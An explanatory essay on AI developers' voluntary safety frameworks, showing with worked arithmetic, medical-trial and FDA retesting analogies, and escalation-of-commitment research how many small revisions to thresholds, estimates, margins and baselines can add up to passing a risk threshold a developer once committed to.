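# How incremental re-estimation can carry AI developers past their own risk thresholds

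## What is a risk threshold, and who can change it?

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will handle the most severe risks from its models. These are usually help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research or escapes human control. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks are built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer has promised to act, for example by tightening security or holding a model back.

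Most of these promises are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. Companies can change the thresholds they set, and several have done so.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version later that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

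Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a threshold, the developer will take a stated action. This form suits dangers that do not exist yet. In 2023, for example, nobody knew when a model would be able to coach a beginner through making a pathogen. Without an if-then commitment, a developer would have had to either pay for heavy safeguards against a model it had not built or improvise once the danger arrived. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives a similar rationale. It also explains that a developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold if it first adds safeguards and then judges the remaining risk acceptable. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and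 eight include conditions for halting development.

Developers have acted on these commitments. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

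Frameworks spread beyond a few pioneers because of a summit. In Seoul in May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the agreement, shows what the companies took on. They were to

- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, with input from trusted actors such as their home governments;
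- explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations;
- monitor how close their models were to a breach;
- say in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold.

In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The agreement also allows their approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that they explain the changes publicly. It has no rule for deciding when such changes have made the promise to stop meaningless.

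### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold, in the strict sense, is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, though people often use the term for any line in a safety framework. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its examples from older industries. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, it is unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, while a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI risk threshold might cap the rise in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

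A capability threshold instead refers to something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison have capability thresholds.

The main reason is that developers can test a capability far more easily than they can estimate a risk. Aviation engineers have decades of accident data and know how their machines fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that AI developers have no such history and may face failures without precedent. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, a developer would have to guess how many people want to carry one out, how many of them would turn to its model, how many would get past the safeguards, and how much the model would help them. But it can test a capability by giving the model a task. Computing power is even easier to measure, but it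 is such a rough indicator of danger that Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

Another difficulty with risk thresholds, they say, is that a company whose release depends on a risk estimate has an incentive to produce a low one. But a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk later. They recommend combining the two types of threshold. A company should first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that level, and make its decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities. In mid-2024 they found no company that seemed to have taken the first step.

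A capability threshold is therefore a proxy for a level of tolerable risk. It rests on a belief, often unstated, that models below the threshold are tolerably safe and models above it are not. That belief can turn out to be wrong in either direction, which gives developers a legitimate reason to move thresholds. But if a developer has never written down how much risk it considers tolerable, outsiders have little to check a move against.

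### The parts of a commitment

Suppose a developer promises that if a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it without strong safeguards against misuse and theft. This promise has six parts, and the developer can revise each one without changing the others.

The threshold itself depends on wording, including what counts as "significant" help and which weapons are covered. METR quotes a 2025 Anthropic threshold that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The corresponding entry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Some readers will see the added words as a clarification, others as a narrowing.

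The developer then tests the model, perhaps by asking it biology questions or by running a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. The results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that some of its tests in the first year under its policy lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. An unchanged model can therefore cross the threshold because the tests improved, or stay under it because they were easier or less thorough.

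Someone has to judge whether a test result meets a threshold. For example, novices with the model might get through twice as many laboratory steps without any of them finishing, and someone must then decide whether the model has significantly helped. Much depends on the burden of proof. A developer that must show its model is safe will add safeguards in a doubtful case, as several did in 2025, while one that waits for proof of danger will not. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that a different threshold, for AI that automates AI research, was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out took more subjective assessment than the company would like.

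A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between the point where it acts and its risk threshold. A careful developer leaves one because models improve between tests and users find new ways to get more out of them. Anthropic's original policy had a "6x scaling buffer", meant to allow roughly sixfold growth in a model's effective computing power between a warning from the tests and the actual danger. The company later reported that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques, and it changed the policy to note this. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also calls for margins, built into the risk tiers that companies define, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

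Whether a model's help crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with, and developers use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons refers to the tools available in 2021. In 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft and Meta compared a model with what was currently available, including other companies' models. If the baseline is fixed, a model that gives a novice substantial help crosses the threshold whatever competitors have released. The same model with the same test results can fall below the threshold if the baseline moves, because a rival's model already gives most of that help. The Frontier Model Forum warns that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk build up. It also warns that fixed baselines could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry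 on.

The last part is the action. "Strong safeguards" could mean filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who gets access, defences against model theft, or all of these at a standard the developer sets. A developer can also make the action depend on what competitors do. Under the version of OpenAI's framework in force in 2025, the company could relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Outside experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) did not agree on what companies should do when a model breaches a threshold.

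### Who can change a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. Board approval has been required since the first version, according to the company's announcement in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. METR's comparison gives the other developers' rules as of December 2025.

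| Developer | Who handles a change | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes a recommendation; the decision follows the company's standard process | Review at least once a year |
| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | Update at least once a year |
| Microsoft | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it before adoption | Discussion every six months; publication "where appropriate" |
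| Magic | The board approves it, with advice from outside experts | The company expects that it may raise its threshold over time |
| G42 | The Executive Leadership Committee approves it | Outside review every year |

METR quotes no rule on approval from Amazon, Meta, Naver, Cohere, xAI or NVIDIA, only statements that they will revisit or update their frameworks. OpenAI's procedure may have changed since. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold.

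None of these procedures requires a regulator or auditor to approve a change, although California law now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change, and the European code of practice asks its signatories to log how and why they updated a framework. The procedures also cover only changes to the framework's text, which a new test or a reinterpretation of old results usually leaves unchanged. Anthropic's board must approve a new threshold, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that depend on it. The exception is decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what other developers' systems already pose), which need the explicit approval of both the board and the Trust.

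### Drift, breach and correction

Drift is a series of small revisions that together permit what the original commitment ruled out, without new evidence that justifies the total change. In the biological weapons example, the developer specifies one year that only weapons capable of mass casualties count. The next year it replaces a trial involving novices with a cheaper written test. Later it adds a rival's model to the baseline, and finally it decides that a borderline result falls short of "significant" help. It then releases, with ordinary safeguards, a model that it would have held back under its original promise. The developer has always followed the rule in force at the time, and it may have had a respectable reason for each revision.

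In an open breach, by contrast, the developer leaves its threshold unchanged but releases a model despite tests showing that it exceeds that threshold. Anyone with access to the test results can tell that the developer broke its commitment.

From outside, a correction can look like drift, because both can end with the release of a model that the old threshold would have ruled out. Suppose the developer learns that its written test measured knowledge found in any textbook, and that novices who scored well on it still failed in the laboratory. The threshold was blocking harmless models, so the developer revises it and publishes the findings. Corrections can also tighten a commitment, such as when a trial shows that a model helps novices more than anyone had assumed.

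Changes to a threshold are drift rather than correction when the evidence doesn't justify the total change. A developer can drift in good faith, with everyone involved believing that they are improving the rule. Comparing an old framework with a new one is enough to show that the developer now permits something it once ruled out. Judging whether the evidence warranted the change requires knowing about the tests and the reasoning behind them, and the developer holds most of that information.

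Developers defend revising their frameworks by saying they wrote the first versions knowing little about the risks or how to measure them. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and says it always meant it to be one. Critics object that the company that profits from a release also writes the rule, runs the test and approves the amendment. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither settles whether a series of revisions, each defensible at the time, can carry a developer past a threshold it once promised to respect, or whether this has already happened.

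## How can small revisions add up to passing a threshold?

Most promises in a safety framework come down to a comparison. The developer estimates how much risk a model poses, multiplies the estimate by a safety margin in case it is too low, and proceeds only if the result is no higher than the threshold:

estimate × safety margin ≤ threshold

A developer can change any of these three terms. It can also measure risk from a different starting point, or repeat a test that gave an unwelcome result. The examples below use invented numbers to show how much such changes can add up to when each is small.

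### Several small changes

Suppose a model has an estimated risk of 100 in arbitrary units, with a margin of 1.3 and a threshold of 100. The model fails because 100 × 1.3 = 130, which exceeds the threshold. The developer's staff then propose three revisions. They could raise the threshold to 115, since the original wording covered some weapons too weak to cause a catastrophe. They could cut the estimate to 85, since part of the test covered knowledge found in any textbook. Or they could cut the margin to 1.1, since the company now tests its models more often, which gives the models less time to improve between tests.

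| Revision | Estimate × margin | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | Fails |
| Raise the threshold | 130 | 115 | Fails |
| Cut the estimate | 110.5 | 100 | Fails |
| Cut the margin | 110 | 100 | Fails |
| Raise the threshold and cut the estimate | 110.5 | 115 | Passes |
| Raise the threshold and cut the margin | 110 | 115 | Passes |
| Cut the estimate and the margin | 93.5 | 100 | Passes |

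No single revision brings the model under the threshold, but any two do. The model's estimated risk starts 30% over the threshold, so the ratio of estimated risk to threshold has to fall by about 23%, and each revision lowers it by 13% to 15%. Smaller revisions also work if there are more of them. After five cuts of 5% each, the model would still be slightly over, at 100.6 against a threshold of 100, and a sixth cut would bring it under.

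The revised rule then applies to every later model. Under the original rule, the highest estimate that could pass was just under 77. If the developer adopts all three revisions and its new test scores every model 15% lower than the old one did, a model that would have scored 122 on the old test can pass. That score is above the original threshold even without a margin.

Whether this is drift depends on the evidence for the revisions taken together. All three revisions may be right, but they may also use the same evidence twice. Suppose the staff cut the estimate because they decide that the old test exaggerated the danger. If they then cut the margin because they consider their estimates cautious, they are relying on caution they have just removed. Someone who reviews either proposal alone could easily miss this.

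### A moving baseline

Some developers judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, so the baseline can move with every release. Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 10% to the risk of the one before. After eight releases, the risk can reach 1.1⁸, or 2.14, times its starting level, even though every release obeyed the rule. If each release added the full 10%, a fixed limit of 1.5 times the starting level would allow the first four, which bring the risk to 1.46 times that level, and stop the fifth, which would raise it to 1.61 times.

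The rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. A developer can't directly release a model that is 21% riskier than its last one, but it can release a weaker version first, which adds 10%, and then the model itself, which adds another 10%. Different companies can also take the steps. If four developers release two models each, and each developer measures its models against the riskiest one on the market, eight 10% increases can raise the risk to 2.14 times its starting level, though no company has made more than two decisions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Each decision looks justified on its own, so the growth in total risk may go unnoticed.

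Part of the problem is that an allowance set as a percentage grows with the risk. In the example, the first release adds 0.10 of the starting risk and the eighth adds 0.19, although both count as 10%. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should state increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A fixed allowance of 0.10 per release would slow the growth but not stop it. The fifth release would bring the risk exactly to the limit of 1.5, and the sixth would exceed it if the limit were not enforced.

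The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends settling on a stable level of tolerable risk before making any marginal comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a concern about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can bring the baseline back down by withdrawing a model it hosts, but it can't recall an open-weight model, so each release raises the baseline permanently.

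There is still a good case for marginal comparisons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that holding back a model may protect nobody if the model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Comparing two models is also easier than estimating the total risk of a catastrophe. And according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a fixed baseline ignores changes in the threats, some of which are unrelated to AI.

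The argument that one more risky model adds little depends on how the harm comes about. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say the argument holds only if criminals know about the existing risky model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt that these conditions are always met. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of people using risky models, so a second model adds harm even if it is no worse than the first. And if each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

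Risk grows in the example because of the 10% allowance, and a moving baseline alone need not increase it. European transport regulators use a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If developers met that standard exactly, the risk after eight releases would be the same as at the start.

In practice, a test can rarely show that two things are exactly equal, so testers accept a small difference. In medicine, for example, non-inferiority trials check that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly worse treatment can pass a trial and become the standard for the next one, making that trial easier to pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that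 are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original, where only the first trial compares the new treatment with that original.

Small losses can add up in medicine when researchers test each generation of a treatment only against the previous one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern for stents and artificial valves. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the margins researchers chose for how much worse a new treatment could be did not, on average, prevent a loss of effect. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* proposes tying the margin partly to the original trials against a placebo. The equivalent for AI is a baseline from before the models in question existed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI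 Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they use one.

### Selective rechecking

A developer can also pass a threshold without revising anything, by repeating a test. Suppose a model is over the threshold, and each test detects this with a probability of 0.8. A single test then wrongly clears the model 20% of the time. Now suppose the developer runs up to three tests and accepts the first one that clears the model. If the tests are independent, all three detect the problem with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the developer wrongly clears the model 49% of the time.

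Repeating a test can make a decision more or less reliable, depending on the rule for when to stop testing. The table compares four such rules, assuming that a safe model passes each test with probability 0.8.

| Rule | Clears a dangerous model | Clears a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 80% |
| Up to three tests, stopping at the first pass | 49% | 99% |
| Three tests, with a majority deciding | 10% | 90% |
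| Three tests, all of which the model must pass | 1% | 51% |

Stopping at the first pass also makes a pass less informative. With one test, a safe model is four times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. With up to three attempts, it is only about twice as likely. An outsider who sees only the final pass can't tell which procedure the developer used.

Real tests are seldom independent. Two biology tests may share questions or use the same weak methods for drawing out what a model can do. If their errors are perfectly correlated, every retest gives the same result as the first test, and the developer clears the dangerous model 20% of the time. If there is a 50% chance that the retests all repeat the first result, and they are otherwise independent, the developer clears the model 34% of the time. Correlation therefore reduces the harm from selective rechecking, but it also weakens the protection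 from requiring several passes. When errors are perfectly correlated, a rule that requires three passes wrongly clears the model 20% of the time instead of 1%. A developer that redesigns the test after each failure is likely to make the errors less correlated, which moves the chance of wrongly clearing the model back towards 49% unless the new tests are also more accurate.

Drug manufacturers have used this strategy. The FDA's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) reports that inspectors found firms repeating a test until a batch passed and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification, a practice known as "testing into compliance". The agency recommends that firms fix the maximum number of retests in advance, keep to it whatever the results, and consider every result when deciding whether to release a batch.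 They may disregard a failure only if they can document an error that caused it.

The guidance also warns against averaging. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of its stated dose, and a batch tests at 89%, then 90%, then 91%. The average, 90%, is acceptable, but the later results tend to confirm the failing first result.

Retesting can still clear a batch properly. In the FDA's example of a justified release, the first result is 89.5% and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory investigation finds no error, the production records show nothing unusual, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The firm might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. An AI developer could make a similar case for disregarding a failed test, but would need the same kind of documented evidence.

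### Why nobody has to act in bad faith

BioPharm International, a trade publication, attributes some misuse of retests and averages to unethical efforts to save a batch, and some to poor training in mathematics. Honest and competent people can also produce a biased result if they look harder for some errors than for others.

Suppose the earlier model's estimated risk of 100 is correct, but only because four mistakes cancel out. Two each make the risk look 12 points too high, and the other two each make it look 12 points too low. The model fails, so the staff look for reasons the test might be too strict, which they might never have done if it had passed. They find and correct the two mistakes that inflated the risk. The estimate falls to 76, and the model passes at 98.8 with the original margin and threshold. Both corrections are valid, but the new estimate is 24 points too low because the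 other two mistakes remain.

People have several psychological reasons for examining bad news more closely than good news, and a tight deadline could have the same effect. The small revisions add up in the same way whatever the cause.

Dividing the work among teams can also hide the combined size of the revisions. One team may design the tests, another set the margin, and a third draft the framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's finding that specialisation can prevent any part of an organisation from seeing the sum of the organisation's deviations. Reviewers may add to the problem by comparing each proposal with the current version, which already contains the earlier revisions.

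### The burden of proof

The examples so far treat the estimate as a single number. In practice a developer has a range, and its decision depends on which end of the range it uses.

Suppose the true risk could be up to 30% above or below the estimate, and the threshold is 100. A developer that must show its model is safe uses the top of the range, which is equivalent to a margin of 1.3, so it can proceed only if its estimate is below 77. A developer that proceeds unless someone shows the model is dangerous uses the bottom of the range, so it can proceed with an estimate as high as 142. Changing the burden of proof therefore almost doubles the highest estimate that can pass, even though the threshold and the tests stay the same.

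In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues cite the case to show how hard it is for a developer to assess even its own model.

Requiring developers to show that a model is safe means that some safe models will be rejected. In the earlier table, the rule that almost never clears a dangerous model also rejects half of the safe ones. A developer that rejects harmless models has a fair reason to reconsider its rule. But developers are most tempted to do so when the evidence is unclear, and test results tend to be least clear when a model is near the threshold.

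Revisions also need to be justified. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article on slippery slopes, observes that actions in law and public policy usually require justification, so a slippery slope is first of all a chain of arguments. How large a change each argument has to justify depends on which version of the rule it starts from. A developer that wants to raise a threshold from 115 to 130 may have to justify an increase of only 13% if it starts from the current figure, but 30% if it starts from the original 100.

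### What the arithmetic leaves out

Few thresholds in AI are numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers mostly use capability thresholds. A threshold worded as "significant help to a novice" cannot be multiplied by 1.3. Researchers have tried to convert such wording into quantities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses companies' cyber thresholds as additional expected harm per year, but it uses its own illustrative values for success probabilities, attack volumes and other inputs. Different values would give different totals, so the conversion itself leaves room for re-estimation.

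The examples also assume that every change goes in the same direction and is as large as the rules permit. If each release added 3% instead of the permitted 10%, eight releases would bring the risk to 1.27 times its starting level, well inside the fixed limit of 1.5. Revisions that tighten a rule can offset others that loosen it. Defences can also improve. For instance, when software companies repair flaws that a model could exploit, the same capability poses less risk. The arithmetic proves that a series of small changes can carry a developer past its original threshold, but finding out how often this happens, and whether loosening outweighs tightening, requires evidence of what developers have done.

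### When slippery-slope arguments fail

The reasoning behind small revisions resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but after enough removals only one grain is left, and nobody would call that a heap. By the same reasoning, if a risk level of 100 is tolerable, 101 must be tolerable too, and so on without end.

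Each step is persuasive because exactly where a threshold sits is partly arbitrary. No one believes that a model at 100 is safe and a model at 101 is catastrophic. But the same reasoning could lower the threshold one point at a time until every model failed, so it isn't a good reason to move the threshold in either direction. A threshold is useful because it stops the series of small revisions somewhere, even if a nearby number would have worked as well. Vague wording makes stopping harder. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes how legal rules that are unclear at their edges can expand by small steps, and "significant" help is unclear in the same way.

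A slippery-slope argument adds the prediction that taking the first step will make later ones more likely. The law professor Eugene Volokh examined how this can happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One mechanism is that people pay little attention to small changes. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, an excerpt from the article on The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that busy people save their effort for large questions and leave small ones to institutions they trust. Journalists also lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. A safety framework that changes slightly twice a year is likely to get less scrutiny than one that changes completely overnight.

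Several small changes are sometimes harder to make than one large change. Volokh points out that if voters oppose every tax increase, however small, a government may find it easier to double a tax at once than to win ten fights over small increases. Critics who suspect drift may likewise contest each edit to a framework, which would make small revisions more trouble for a developer than a single large one.

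The argument also fails if nothing would lead the developer from one revision to the next. In the first example, a developer that raises its threshold to 115 still has a model that fails, but raising the threshold gives it no reason to cut the margin. Anyone predicting the second revision has to explain what would cause it, such as commercial pressure or a habit of accepting weak justifications. A fixed limit can also stop the sequence, as the cap of 1.5 does in the second example.

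Finally, the threshold that results from a series of small revisions may be the right one. Suppose the original threshold of 100 was a guess, and a series of trials shows that serious harm begins only at 200. A developer that publishes the trials and moves its threshold to 150 in five steps has followed the evidence. A critic who warned at the first step that the threshold would end up at 150 would have been correct, but the warning would not have been a reason to keep it at 100.

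## Why do people keep going with a project after bad news?

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a chosen course of action after signs that it is failing. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by giving students imaginary money to invest. Similarly, AI developers' attachment to models they have already decided to build might lead them to make one small revision to a safety framework after another.

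### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, published the first experiment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. About 240 business undergraduates each played an executive at an invented company, Adams & Smith, whose earnings were falling. They read ten years of sales and earnings figures for its two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one division. The students then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years, and could split another $20 million between them in any proportion.

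Staw varied who made the first choice and how it turned out. Some students made the choice themselves and wrote a short justification, while others learned that another executive had already made it. Some students saw the chosen division return to profit while the other division sank further into loss, and the rest saw the reverse.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice of which division to fund gave that division 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, after bad news, and 46%, or about $9.2 million, after good news. Students who had inherited someone else's choice showed a weaker tendency to put more money into the failing division. Staw concluded that people invest more in a failing project partly to justify having started it.

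### Did the result hold up?

Other researchers have had mixed success repeating Staw's result. Armstrong and colleagues used his case materials but changed the investment to advertising or product design. They ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, the students with bad news gave their original division less than the students with good news did. In the other two they gave it more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

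Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, and saw no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), translated Staw's story into Polish and gave it to another 365 people. The participants gave more money to divisions that had done well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. The researchers left out the written justification, which could matter if explaining a choice is part of what commits people to it. But the students in the 1993 experiments wrote down their reasons and didn't escalate either.

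Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) gave everyone bad news in two of the experiments in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*. In both, people who had made the first choice themselves invested significantly more than people who had inherited it.

| Experiment | Made the first choice, bad news | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | 64.8% | 46.0% (made the choice, good news) |
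| Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven comparisons | 54.1% | 55.2% (made the choice, good news) |
| Schultze and colleagues, second experiment | 50.0% | 42.8% (inherited the choice, bad news) |
| Schultze and colleagues, third experiment | 57.4% | 43.3% (inherited the choice, bad news) |

*Share of the new money that went to the division chosen first.*

The results of more recent tests are also mixed. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that subjects reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists one failure and one mixed result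 for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

In 2012 Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. Jackson and colleagues (2018) report that it reviewed over 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time on a project. Personal responsibility, confidence, threats to the decision maker's ego and nearness to completion were also associated with more escalation, while people escalated less when they expected to regret investing further. A meta-analysis can overstate an effect if journals tend not to publish null results, and Białek and colleagues want larger replications before anyone takes the effect for granted. Responsibility probably makes people escalate in some settings, but less reliably than Staw's original result suggests.

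### Possible causes

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People who feel responsible for a failure want to believe their decision was sound, and investing more lets them keep believing it. Something similar may happen with hiring. In a 1982 experiment by Bazerman and colleagues, people who had selected an employee rated that employee's poor performance more favorably than people who had not made the choice.

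People may also keep investing after bad news because they still believe in their original choice. Someone who chooses between two divisions picks the one that looks better to them, and a few bad years may not change their mind. Someone who inherits the choice might have preferred the other division all along. The first person will then invest more in the chosen division than the second, even if neither needs to save face. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contribute to escalation but that it can occur without them.

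Sunk costs are money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot get back. They shouldn't affect a decision about the future, but they often do. In a classic experiment, people imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another that they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket was refundable. Of 61 people, 33 chose the more expensive trip. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated an older set of experiments and found that the effects of money already spent mostly held up, while the effects of time were less stable. Another team found the usual sunk-cost effect when people answered hypothetical questions, and the opposite effect when the same people took part in a behavioural task.

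A third possibility is that people look for information that supports their earlier decision. The evidence for this came mainly from a 1987 study by Conlon and Parks, in which people responsible for a failing project preferred information about its past. But the study had only 12 people in each group, and they most often chose an item explaining why the project had succeeded or failed, which anyone trying to make a good decision would want to read. Schultze and colleagues repeated the test with more people and added expert reports whose summaries made clear whether they supported the original decision. People responsible for a failure did not avoid criticism. Of them, 39% chose a supportive report, compared with 46% of everyone else.

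After reading the reports, people who had made the first choice did rate the same evidence as more favourable to further investment than people who had inherited that choice. This difference accounted for about a third of the effect of responsibility on how much they invested. It may arise partly because people pay more attention to information they disagree with, and so find more of its weaknesses. The same process could affect the developer in the previous section's example, which corrects only the mistakes that inflate its risk estimate. Its staff could read every unwelcome test result and still end up with a biased estimate, because they would examine the welcome results less closely.

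Nearness to completion is easy to confuse with sunk costs, because a project that is almost finished has usually used most of its budget. Some early experiments on sunk costs did not separate the two, though they have different implications. Suppose a project has cost $90 million, needs another $10 million, and will be worth $30 million when finished. It was a bad investment overall, but finishing it is worth $20 million more than giving up. Being nearly finished is a good reason to continue if the estimate of the remaining cost is accurate, but having already spent $90 million is not.

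Stopping can also damage a reputation. A manager whose career depends on avoiding visible failures may continue a project when the company would be better off without it. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that people who escalate are both more trusted and more trustworthy. But its participants escalated as often in private as in public, so a wish to impress others can't have been the main reason. Sleesman and colleagues likewise found little connection between public evaluation of a decision and escalation.

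### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In 1966, the Long Island Lighting Company, an electricity supplier in New York State, announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years, the cost rose to more than $5 billion (Ross and Staw, 1993, *Organizational Escalation and Exit*). The company abandoned the project under an agreement with the state before the plant began operating.

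The final cost was about 67 times the first estimate. Inflation explains part of the increase, since American consumer prices nearly quadrupled over the period, but the cost still grew about seventeenfold in real terms. Before adjusting for inflation, the increase averaged 20% a year over 23 years. The actual increases were probably much less even, but a company could reach such a total through annual overruns that might each look manageable next to the previous year's figure.

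Repeated estimates can keep a project going even when decision-makers ignore sunk costs. Suppose a finished plant would be worth $1 billion and engineers expect it to cost $600 million. The company goes ahead, but when the money is gone, the engineers say they need another $600 million to finish. The first $600 million is already spent either way, so the company still expects to gain $400 million by finishing the plant. If the same thing happens once more, the company will have spent $1.8 billion on a plant worth $1 billion. Each decision was correct if the latest estimate was. But the company should have trusted the third estimate less than the first, because the previous two had proved far too low.

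Risk estimates can go wrong in the same way. If a developer repeatedly finds that its earlier tests understated what its models could do, it has a reason to raise its next estimate or keep a wider safety margin. A developer that looks only at its latest test would miss this pattern.

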